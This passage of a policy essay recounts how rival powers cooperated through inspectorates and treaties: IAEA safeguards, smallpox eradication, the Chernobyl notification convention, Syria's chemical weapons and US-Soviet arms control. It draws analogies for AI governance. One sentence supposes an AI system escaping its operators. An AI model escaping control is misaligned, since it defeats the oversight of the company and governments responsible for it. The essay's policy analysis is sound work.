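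The two superpowers may not have feared the same thing. In March 1967 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told Romanian officials that the treaty was "mainly directed against" West Germany and the NATO countries, and he hoped it would help to break NATO up. President Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, called the treaty a way of organising "the noncommunist world". Brezhnev was trying to persuade a reluctant ally, so he may have exaggerated. Still, each side expected the treaty to help it in the rivalry. The danger was also only partly external to that rivalry, since West Germany, the country that worried Moscow most, was an ally of the United States.

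### Inspectors whom both sides could accept

Nuclear inspection began in the 1950s, when countries that exported reactors and fuel made their customers promise to use them peacefully, and some sent their own inspectors to check. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, gradually took over this work.

Many buyers would have preferred the old arrangement. David Fischer, a former IAEA official, recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1997) that they found a visit by friendly Americans tolerable but the idea of unknown foreigners, possibly from an enemy country, "little short of outrageous". The Soviet Union also opposed the agency's first inspection system, which covered only small research reactors when it began in 1961, but reversed its position in 1963.

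West Germany's case shows why the superpowers needed an international inspectorate. Euratom, a Western European nuclear body, already inspected West German plants, and its members thought that was enough. But they all belonged to NATO, and the Soviet Union would not take their word. It agreed to inspections under the treaty only if the IAEA's inspectors covered Euratom's members too, and settling the terms took about another year. Without the agency, the United States would have had to vouch for its own allies to a rival that had no reason to believe it.

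Inspections under the treaty, which the agency calls safeguards, work as follows:

1. A state without nuclear weapons signs an agreement with the IAEA and declares all its nuclear material. The agency reviews the design of each plant.
2. The plant's operator keeps accounts of the material that enters, leaves and remains, and the government reports these to the agency.
3. Inspectors audit the accounts, count and measure the material, and take samples for laboratory analysis. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits.
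4. The agency compares the accounts with the measured stock. An unexplained gap may mean that someone has diverted material.
5. If the agency's governing board finds that the state has broken its agreement, it reports this to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The agency aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", the amount from which a state might be able to make one weapon, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. It tries to do so within one month if the plutonium is already separated, or within three months if it is still in spent fuel. These intervals reflect how long a state would need to turn the material into something usable in a bomb. Inspectors cannot always detect a loss that quickly. Carlson and colleagues note that at the largest plants for separating plutonium, accounting alone could not detect the loss of 8 kilograms over a year.

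The bigger weakness was that inspectors looked only where governments told them to. In 1971 the states negotiating the new system limited routine access to agreed points within each plant and tightened limits on how often inspectors could come. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had run a secret weapons programme. Some of the work took place in buildings next to ones the IAEA was inspecting, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*.

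Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that requires a state to declare much more and lets inspectors visit places beyond its declared plants. By the end of 2024, 137 of the 182 states with full safeguards agreements had one in force. The IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of those 137 states.

Even with the protocol, inspectors depend on national intelligence to know where to search. Fischer pointed out that in 1977 a Soviet satellite found South Africa's preparations for a nuclear test, and that American satellites revealed two undeclared facilities in North Korea. The framework therefore works best when rival governments also spy and are willing to share some of what they find.

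Inspections also require a minimum of peace. The agency stopped its verification work in Iran when Israel attacked in June 2025, and by the end of that month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors (IAEA, 2026). The United States bombed three of Iran's nuclear facilities on 22 June. In January 2026 the agency warned Iran that, without reports and access, it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material. Iran answered that acts of aggression had made normal safeguards untenable, according to a later IAEA (2026) report. Verification stopped again after the United States and Israel renewed their attacks on 28 February 2026, as the Institute for Science and International Security (2026) noted in June. The United States had helped create the inspection system but used force against a state under inspection, which gives other governments reason to wonder how much compliance would protect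 them.

### A club of suppliers

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. This did not break the Non-Proliferation Treaty because India had never joined it. The gap was in export controls. Exporters were competing for reactor sales, so a country that insisted on strict conditions could lose an order to one that did not.

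The US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, authorised secret talks to close this gap. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* records that seven suppliers founded what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada, West Germany and Japan. A deal between the superpowers would not have been enough because French and West German companies were selling too. A small group could also include France, an exporter that had not joined the universal treaty.

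The 48 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agree to sell nuclear goods only under IAEA safeguards, and normally only to countries that accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. This gives buyers a commercial reason to admit inspectors, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty alone does not provide.

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have applied its rules less strictly when a sale or an exception helped them against a rival. In 2008 the group exempted India from its requirement that buyers accept international safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. The United States had urged the exemption, partly because it wanted India as a counterweight to China. China has since opposed India's membership and sold Pakistan reactors that several other members think violate the group's rules. The group has survived these disputes, but its main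 requirement no longer applies equally to all countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### The complaint of unequal treatment

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only five states may keep nuclear weapons. Italian officials complained in 1968 that this gave other countries "second-class status". With China and Pakistan as neighbours, India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, refused to give up the option of building a bomb. Within the Soviet bloc, Romania's leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, told Brezhnev that the draft was "one-sided" because it did not require the nuclear powers to disarm or to promise not to use their weapons against states that had none.

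Nuclear inspection is also unequal. States without nuclear weapons must accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material, while the five nuclear powers open facilities to inspectors under voluntary offer agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

Brezhnev answered that Soviet weapons already protected Romania, which was unlikely to reassure a government that also wanted protection from Moscow. His foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, argued more convincingly that no treaty could solve every problem at once, and that waiting for a perfect one would let nuclear weapons spread. A third reply, which the negotiations support, is that countries without nuclear weapons gain most from their neighbours' restraint. Pakistan would not sign because India would not, and Argentina and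 Chile held back because of Brazil, which suggests that these governments cared more about their neighbours than about the superpowers' privileges.

These replies make a good case for accepting inequality in 1968, but a weaker one for keeping it. In Article VI the nuclear powers promised to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, with no deadline. In 1995 the other members agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, and according to Selezneva, the United States and Russia played a large part in persuading them. After that, the other members could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire.

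Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet about every five years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) notes that this was the first time three review conferences in a row had failed, although this one came remarkably close to agreement. The immediate obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026).

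Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes this quarrel partly to an old complaint, that the five nuclear powers are unwilling to talk seriously about disarmament. At the conference, the United States and China publicly attacked each other's nuclear policies. Yet Flatoff and Kimball report that the five also worked together to remove from the draft specific commitments to reduce their arsenals and their reliance on them. Like the superpowers' earlier collusion against the spread of nuclear weapons, this was cooperation between rivals, but it had the less attractive purpose of protecting a privilege they share.

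The drafters also dropped a reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Trump and Xi reached an agreement on military AI six months later, which suggests that two governments can agree on this subject more easily than the treaty's 191 parties, who must decide by consensus.

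The American delegate suggested that the review process might have lost its relevance. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, replied in effect that the treaty's legal obligations remained in force, but urged members to take three consecutive failures "very seriously". She is right on both points. Inspectors do not need a review document to do their work, but states that see no movement on disarmament have less reason to accept new inspection agreements such as the Additional Protocol. The next conference is in 2031.

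### Smallpox

The Soviet Union started the campaign against smallpox in 1958, when its deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed to the annual assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) that the world eradicate the disease. The Soviets had recently returned to the organisation after boycotting it for most of a decade. They offered 25 million doses of freeze-dried vaccine, which survives in hot climates, and had donated about 1.4 billion by the end of the campaign.

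For several years little happened in the campaign against smallpox, because WHO spent much more on malaria, the American priority. In 1966 the World Health Assembly narrowly approved an intensified programme with about $2.4 million a year from WHO's regular budget. The United States also paid for vaccination in 20 countries of West and Central Africa. An American, Donald Henderson, took charge of the WHO programme. According to Henderson, WHO's director-general expected the campaign to fail and wanted an American in charge so that the United States would share the blame.

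Between 1967 and 1979, foreign donors spent about $98 million on eradicating smallpox and the affected countries spent about $200 million. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in May 1980, a few months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan.

The superpowers often gave smallpox vaccine directly to friendly countries. WHO tested the quality of vaccine from different producers, ran the search for cases across borders, and sent international commissions to confirm that each country was free of the disease. Countries could safely stop vaccinating only if they believed everyone else's results. But a state could get rid of smallpox at home without WHO, as China did in the 1960s, while the People's Republic was still outside the organisation.

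The superpowers also had little reason to quarrel over smallpox, since neither had the disease at home and neither would gain an advantage over the other by ending it. They cooperated fully on eradication, which required no inspections of Soviet or American laboratories, but their cooperation did not extend to the virus's use as a weapon. The lack of inspections mattered because Soviet military scientists were developing the virus as a weapon, according to Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who defected in 1992. Eradication made the virus more useful as a weapon because people stopped being vaccinated.

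### Nuclear accidents

On 28 April 1986 workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation from Chernobyl, where a Soviet reactor had exploded two days earlier. Moscow confirmed the accident that evening. In early May the leaders of the main Western economies called for a treaty on reporting such accidents, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an international warning system less than two weeks later. IAEA members adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September, and it entered into force in October.

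The country where an accident happens must give notice if radioactive material has been released, or is likely to be, and has crossed or may cross a border in a way that could matter for another state's radiological safety. It must immediately tell the IAEA, and must also tell the states that are or may be affected, either directly or through the agency. It must report what happened, when and where, and then supply the data that others need to protect their people. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although states may report them voluntarily.

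A hotline between Washington and Moscow would not have helped Sweden or Poland, which lay in the path of the fallout, so the agreement had to include more countries.

The convention has worked better for accidents that a government could not hide. Japan reported to the IAEA from the first day of the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, though the agency's director general flew to Tokyo a week later to ask for more information. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that any accident had happened there. The amounts reaching other countries were tiny, so Russia may not have had a legal duty to report. The government with the most reason to hide an accident is the first to judge whether it is serious enough to report. An agreement on reporting AI incidents would have the same problem,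 and an incident might leave no physical trace for other countries to detect.

### Syria's chemical weapons

After a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, the United States prepared to bomb the government of Bashar al-Assad. Russia, Assad's main ally, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. The American and Russian foreign ministers agreed on a plan and a timetable in Geneva on 14 September.

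The United States and Russia needed others to carry out their 2013 plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons. Syria would not have let American officials search its bases, and the United States would not have trusted a Russian search. The inspectors came from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the global treaty banning these arms. Syria joined the treaty as part of the deal, and the UN Security Council made the plan binding on 27 September. The first inspectors were able to reach Damascus just four days later, on 1 October, because the OPCW already had trained staff, laboratories and procedures.

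Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Syrian forces destroyed the declared production equipment by the start of November 2013 while inspectors watched. Danish and Norwegian ships carried the chemicals out of the country, with Russian and Chinese vessels among the escorts, and the last declared chemicals left on 23 June 2014. An American ship, the *Cape Ray*, neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material at sea.

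Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete, and chlorine attacks began while the declared weapons were still being removed. In 2015 the United States and Russia agreed to let a joint UN and OPCW team identify those responsible. When the team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including one with sarin in April 2017, Russia rejected the findings and used its veto to end the team's mandate that November. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted, over Russian objections, to let the organisation's own staff assign responsibility. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors visit sites that Assad's had never declared.

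Whether the operation succeeded depends on which goal is being judged. It removed a large stock of weapons during a civil war, which bombing probably could not have done. Russia helped while disarmament protected its ally from an American attack, but stopped when the inspectors' findings threatened that ally.

### Nuclear terrorism

In 2004 governments learned that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist, had run a private network that sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. That April the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1540, an American initiative. It requires every state to ban terrorists and other private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, to guard dangerous materials, and to control exports. No bilateral deal could have imposed these duties on some 190 countries. Several governments objected that fifteen Council members were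 writing law for everybody else. Verification is also weak, because states report on their laws to a committee that has no inspectors and mostly helps them find assistance.

In July 2006, Presidents Bush and Putin launched the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism. The United States and Russia co-chaired it, and it grew to 89 partner countries. Members joined voluntarily and practised tasks such as detecting smuggled nuclear material and tracing its origin.

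The two efforts fared differently when relations collapsed. In late 2014, after seizing Crimea, Russia ended most joint work on guarding nuclear material on its territory, but the Global Initiative continued. Its activities stopped after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, because the forum could not easily meet when its two chairs were no longer working together. Resolution 1540 stayed in force, and in November 2022 the Security Council extended the committee's mandate for ten years. Russia and the United States still saw nuclear terrorists as a threat, but they could no longer run a joint project. Keeping the resolution only required each of them to leave an existing rule in place.

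### Selected successes and the case of COVID-19

People remember these cases because they produced results. CNA says it chose its three cases from the early Cold War partly so that policymakers could learn from the pioneers of nuclear cooperation. That selection makes sense for practical advice, but it cannot show how often rivals facing a common danger manage to cooperate. Answering that question would also require cases in which rivals tried to cooperate and failed, and cases in which they never tried.

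The response to COVID-19 is the obvious example of failure. WHO was again in charge, with much stronger rules than it had in the 1960s. Since 2007 its regulations have required governments to report a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. But WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan from public sources, on 31 December 2019, and had to ask China for details. Chinese officials did not confirm that the disease was spreading between people until 20 January, and WHO had no right to send investigators without China's consent. The United States suspended its funding for WHO in April 2020 and announced in July that it would leave, accusing the organisation of deference to Beijing. The Security Council did not adopt a resolution on the pandemic until 1 July, partly because Washington and Beijing could not agree on whether to mention WHO. WHO estimates that about 15 million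 more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal times.

The existence of a framework therefore cannot by itself explain the success against smallpox. The diseases differed, and there was no COVID-19 vaccine at the start, but the politics differed too. Smallpox came from neither superpower, and reporting a case embarrassed neither. COVID-19 emerged inside one of the rivals, so each early report could be used as evidence against that country's government. Chernobyl was similar, and there too the first warning came from abroad.

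It is also unclear whether the successful cases would have turned out differently without a framework. American intelligence in the mid-1960s thought that as many as 15 countries had reasons to develop nuclear weapons, and only five more did so after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The National Security Archive cites scholars who credit the treaty with much of the difference and another who puts more weight on leaders' domestic political survival, a disagreement that one case history cannot resolve.

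The cases show that intense rivals can still work together, and they show some of the ways this becomes possible. In West Germany and Syria, an outside inspectorate supplied findings that neither power would have accepted from the other. Arrangements may also last longer when they do not need the rivals' continuing agreement. OPCW members could outvote Russia, while a veto ended the joint team in Syria and the Global Initiative stopped when its two chairs fell out. This pattern comes from only a handful of cases, and the war in Iran shows that inspectors with a permanent mandate can still lose access.

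The prospects for cooperation on AI depend heavily on where the danger starts. AI-assisted crime against both the United States and China would be closer to smallpox or nuclear terrorism. A system that escaped its operators would probably come from an American or Chinese company, and that company's government would have to decide whether to tell other countries promptly, as Moscow had to after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986 and Beijing had to during the COVID-19 outbreak in January 2020.

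## Case histories of rivals limiting each other's weapons

Washington and Moscow worked together against smallpox and nuclear smuggling while pointing thousands of nuclear weapons at each other. Their record of limiting those weapons is uneven. By February 2026 every treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals had ended, but a 1963 communications link and a 1972 naval agreement were still in place.

### Agreements against accident and misreading

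During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from Khrushchev about how to end it. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, the hotline. It began as a pair of teleprinters, not the red telephone of popular imagination. Each leader writes in his own language and the other side translates, which gives both time to think and avoids mistakes a live interpreter might make.

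The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Soviet commanders could have mistaken the flights for the start of an American intervention, so President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the aircraft were going and why.

A hotline helps only when both sides are willing to talk. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the secure line between the Russian and American presidents was not in use. The United States and China have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008, but in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A channel for AI incidents between Washington and Beijing could fail in the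 same way.

The Incidents at Sea agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, sets rules for how their warships behave near each other. In the 1960s their ships shadowed each other closely, sometimes aimed their guns at each other and occasionally collided. An American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with two Soviet ships on consecutive days in May 1967. The agreement requires captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, to avoid aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at its ships, and to use agreed signals to announce what they are about to do. Each government must give a few days' warning of dangerous exercises. Naval officers from the two countries are supposed to meet every year to review the incidents each side complains of.

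The agreement does not apply to submarines under water, whose movements neither navy wanted to reveal, and this helps explain why it lasted. It requires no inspection, exposes no secrets and does not change the size of either fleet, so neither side gains an advantage by signing it. A captain who breaks the rules does so in full view of the ship he is threatening, so violations are discovered almost immediately. The yearly meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when the United States cut many other contacts.

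The agreement's survival does not prove that it worked, however, because an agreement that requires little is easy to keep. American naval officials reported fewer dangerous encounters after 1972, but the record from before the agreement is patchy. The agreement also did not settle the disputes behind the encounters. In February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones off Crimea because the governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to sail there. In April 2016, Russian attack aircraft flew within about ten metres of an American destroyer in the Baltic.

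Two governments could agree on and run either arrangement by themselves, without an international framework. A wider body became useful later, when more navies were operating close together. In 2014 the navies of 21 Pacific countries, including China and the United States, adopted a similar code for unplanned encounters. The code is voluntary and does not cover the coast guard ships that China often uses in disputed waters.

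### Missiles that satellites could count

Limiting weapons is harder because each side must show that it has kept its promise. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union began by limiting weapons that satellites could see. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, later reduced to one, on the reasoning that a country open to retaliation will not attack first. A separate Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. Coe and Vaynman call an arrangement like this a closed deal.

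Each side could use satellites to count the other's silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile. The United States had begun to put several warheads on one missile in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed a few years later. Both sides' warhead totals rose by thousands while they kept to the limit on launchers.

The Interim Agreement also shows how much rivals care about relative gains. It left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054. The American negotiators thought this acceptable because their country led in bombers and multiple warheads, which the agreement did not limit. Congress was still unhappy and asked that any later treaty give the two sides equal numbers.

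The ABM Treaty survived a serious violation. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Moscow insisted for years that the radar was for tracking satellites, then admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to dismantle it. The treaty ended after President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, arguing that the United States needed defences against countries such as North Korea, which the treaty did not bind.

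### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. Inspectors watched missiles being destroyed, visited bases at short notice and were stationed outside one missile factory in each country.

A complete ban is easier to check than a ceiling because a single missile proves a violation, but inspectors must be able to recognise that missile. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe the hardest case, in which the Soviet Union's banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as its permitted SS-25. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors measured the neutrons coming from a missile to tell which type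 it was. They did not have to open the missile, and the measurement revealed little else about it.

The Americans at first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. When Soviet negotiators showed signs of accepting, American agencies and weapons companies realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States. Because of this transparency-security trade-off, Washington narrowed its proposal, even though it had always demanded openness.

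Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty stopped in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States, relying on its own intelligence, accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire banned missiles. In January 2019 Russian officers displayed a missile canister and launcher, but observers could not tell the missile's range from its canister. The treaty ended that August, partly because of cheating and partly because China was not a party to it. An American commander had told Congress in 2017 that about 95% of China's missile force would have violated the treaty if China had been a party.

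### The end of New START

New START, in force from February 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. The two sides agreed to count each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, which satellites could not do in 1972. In one common type of visit, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile at a base carried. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the hosts opened its front end so that the inspectors could count the warheads, which were covered to hide their design. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. The two sides also exchanged data twice a year and told each other when weapons moved.

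New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia refused them in August 2022, and in February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though he said Russia would stay within its limits. Drozdenko (2026), in *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*, describes this as an attempt to use the treaty as leverage against American aid to Ukraine. Unlike the Incidents at Sea agreement, New START gave Russia something to withhold, because the United States valued the data.

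New START could be extended only once (Dumbacher, *Nukes Without Limits*), and Biden and Putin used that extension in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did too. According to NTI, Trump first said that this sounded "like a good idea", but in January 2026 he told the *New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires." The treaty expired on 5 February without an American answer to the offer (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

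The United States defended letting the treaty expire by arguing that the world had changed. The day after the expiry, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that "a bilateral treaty with only one nuclear power is simply inappropriate", according to RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government. His objection had merit, because China's arsenal is growing fast and a ceiling agreed with Russia does not cover it. But keeping the old limits for a year would not have prevented talks with China. Russia has also long answered demands to include China by asking to include Britain and France, and each added country makes a treaty harder to conclude.

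Little followed the end of New START. In their podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal in which the United States and Russia would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. At the end of September, after those six months had passed, Kremlin spokesman Peskov said that negotiations should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

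It is too early to tell how much the loss matters. Each country can still count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, as in 1972, and neither can build long-range missiles quickly. But both can add warheads to existing missiles within months, and the inspectors who used to count those warheads are gone. NTI also points to the loss of the joint commission where the two sides raised complaints, which leaves each to plan for the worst.

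The ABM and INF treaties ended partly because of third countries, and New START ended after a war, on the date set in the treaty. None of these treaties ended because inspectors failed, and better verification alone would not have saved any of them.

### A ban without inspectors and a ban with them

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans a whole class of weapon and is open to every country, but it has no inspectors. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and did not think they were worth an argument about inspection. A country that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

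The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then greatly expanded its own weapons programme. It founded a network of civilian-looking institutes called Biopreparat, and at its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and many Western scientists believed them. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992, after a senior scientist had defected and described the programme.

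The lack of inspections made both sides more suspicious. Ken Alibek, the official whose account of the smallpox programme appears above, wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind after visiting American sites in December 1991 and finding no weapons work. In 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit each other's laboratories, but the visits broke down within a few years, largely over access to military sites.

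Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating an inspection protocol in 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would expose the secrets of drug companies and American biodefence research, yet still miss a hidden weapons programme, because a small laboratory can do the work and clean up quickly. Biotechnology falls in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone" for much the same reasons.

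Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons have verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes in all. Russia finished destroying its stockpile in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants that could make weapons.

Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention have limits. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of any site in another, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years. American law lets the president refuse such an inspection on grounds of national security and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. A few grams of a chemical can also escape notice, because the inspection regime was designed to find thousands of tonnes. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical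 Attacks* (2026) reports that Britain put sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories in July 2026. Britain links them to the nerve agent used against a former Russian spy in England in 2018, and to the chemical thought to have killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024. Russia denies responsibility.

Inspection may not explain the whole difference between the two bans. The chemical treaty came after the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow had already agreed to destroy most of their stocks, and chemical weapons leave bulky evidence that is hard to move quickly. The Soviet leaders of the 1970s might have refused a biological treaty with inspectors. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), by Richard Guthrie, who has followed the meetings for two decades, credits the weaker biological convention with a major part in keeping these weapons from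 becoming widespread. The convention seems to have worked better on countries that had little interest in such weapons than on the Soviet Union, which wanted them.

### Verifying the biological ban with AI

On 23 September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This looked like a reversal, because the United States had opposed formal verification for more than two decades. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Russia called the idea "brilliant". Carnegie saw an opportunity that the convention's other members were missing.

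Little came of it. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a blog post by an observer with 29 years of experience of these meetings, records that the White House published no plan and that the American delegation submitted no paper to the talks in Geneva that December. The delegation held a lunchtime event on 15 December instead. According to the flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), the event would explain how AI could help with "implementation, verification, and enforcement". DiNanno, who gave the main speech, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI.

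These uses are reasonable, but they do not solve the convention's problem. Software can find gaps by comparing declarations with scientific papers and trade records. Someone must then be allowed to visit the laboratory, and no member has a duty to let anyone in. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* likewise argues that AI cannot create a verification regime that the members have not agreed to, though it could help them make better use of what they already share.

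Meanwhile, the formal talks were moving slowly towards a modest result. A working group has spent four years on a report that would, among other things, set up a further group to discuss verification, possibly including legally binding measures. CBW Events reports that the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" when the working group met in August 2026. Russia and Iran had been the main objectors in earlier sessions, and Russia had blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting in December 2025. By the end of August, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text. The rest included some of the hardest questions, such as whether exporters may refuse to sell biological equipment. An Italian ambassador warned that without agreement in December, the whole process "risks imploding".

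The last session opened on 7 December 2026. Guterres told the delegates in a video message that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance, and that AI is making the means of developing biological weapons easier to obtain (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)). The group will report to a review conference in 2027. Even if that conference fully succeeds, it would only start talks about verification, fifty-two years after the ban took effect.

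James Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls demands for an international deal on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". The convention's history supports him on inspection, but it may not rule out narrower promises, such as screening DNA orders, which each government can enforce at home and which protect it even if its rivals don't follow.

### The three-power declaration of November 2026

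On 19 November 2026 Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen, in southern China, and issued a joint declaration. It is short, and Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) gives its four points:

- The three countries committed themselves to reforming the United Nations, without saying how.
- They plan to increase the supply of refined petroleum products.
- They stressed state consent and the immunity of state officials, and agreed that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies "must not abuse their jurisdiction".
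- They reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

The peace declaration released by Trump, Xi and Putin sets no limits on weapons and no timetable for dialogue. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

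This can be read as a first step, since the three countries had almost no nuclear talks under way. American and Chinese officials last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China then declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Washington had broken off its talks with Moscow over Ukraine. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement did not repeat China's traditional demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins arms control talks. But Beijing may not have dropped the demand, because Trump told Fox News the same morning that when China is asked to stop building weapons, it wants to know whether he would give up 2,000. Daryl Kimball, who directs the association, welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but said that "we need much more than rhetoric".

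He has reason to be cautious, because that sentence has preceded both disarmament and war. Reagan and Gorbachev first used it in 1985, two years before the INF Treaty. The five recognised nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the following month.

Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, thinks great powers are exempting themselves from rules. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," he told Reuters. The attack on international courts struck him most. The International Criminal Court has had an arrest warrant out for Putin since 2023 over alleged war crimes in Ukraine, and none of the three countries is a member of the court.

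The two readings are compatible, since governments that resist outside judges can still bargain with one another. Arms control treaties also rest on state consent. The third point is harder to reconcile with bodies that can act against a great power's wishes. In 2018, for example, members of the chemical weapons inspectorate outvoted Russia to let it assign blame for chemical attacks in Syria. If the three governments apply this view in other fields, they might accept a nuclear or AI agreement whose monitors report facts to the parties, but not one whose monitors assign blame. The declaration is weak evidence for such a broad forecast because it does not mention AI or inspection.

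### How far the nuclear analogy reaches

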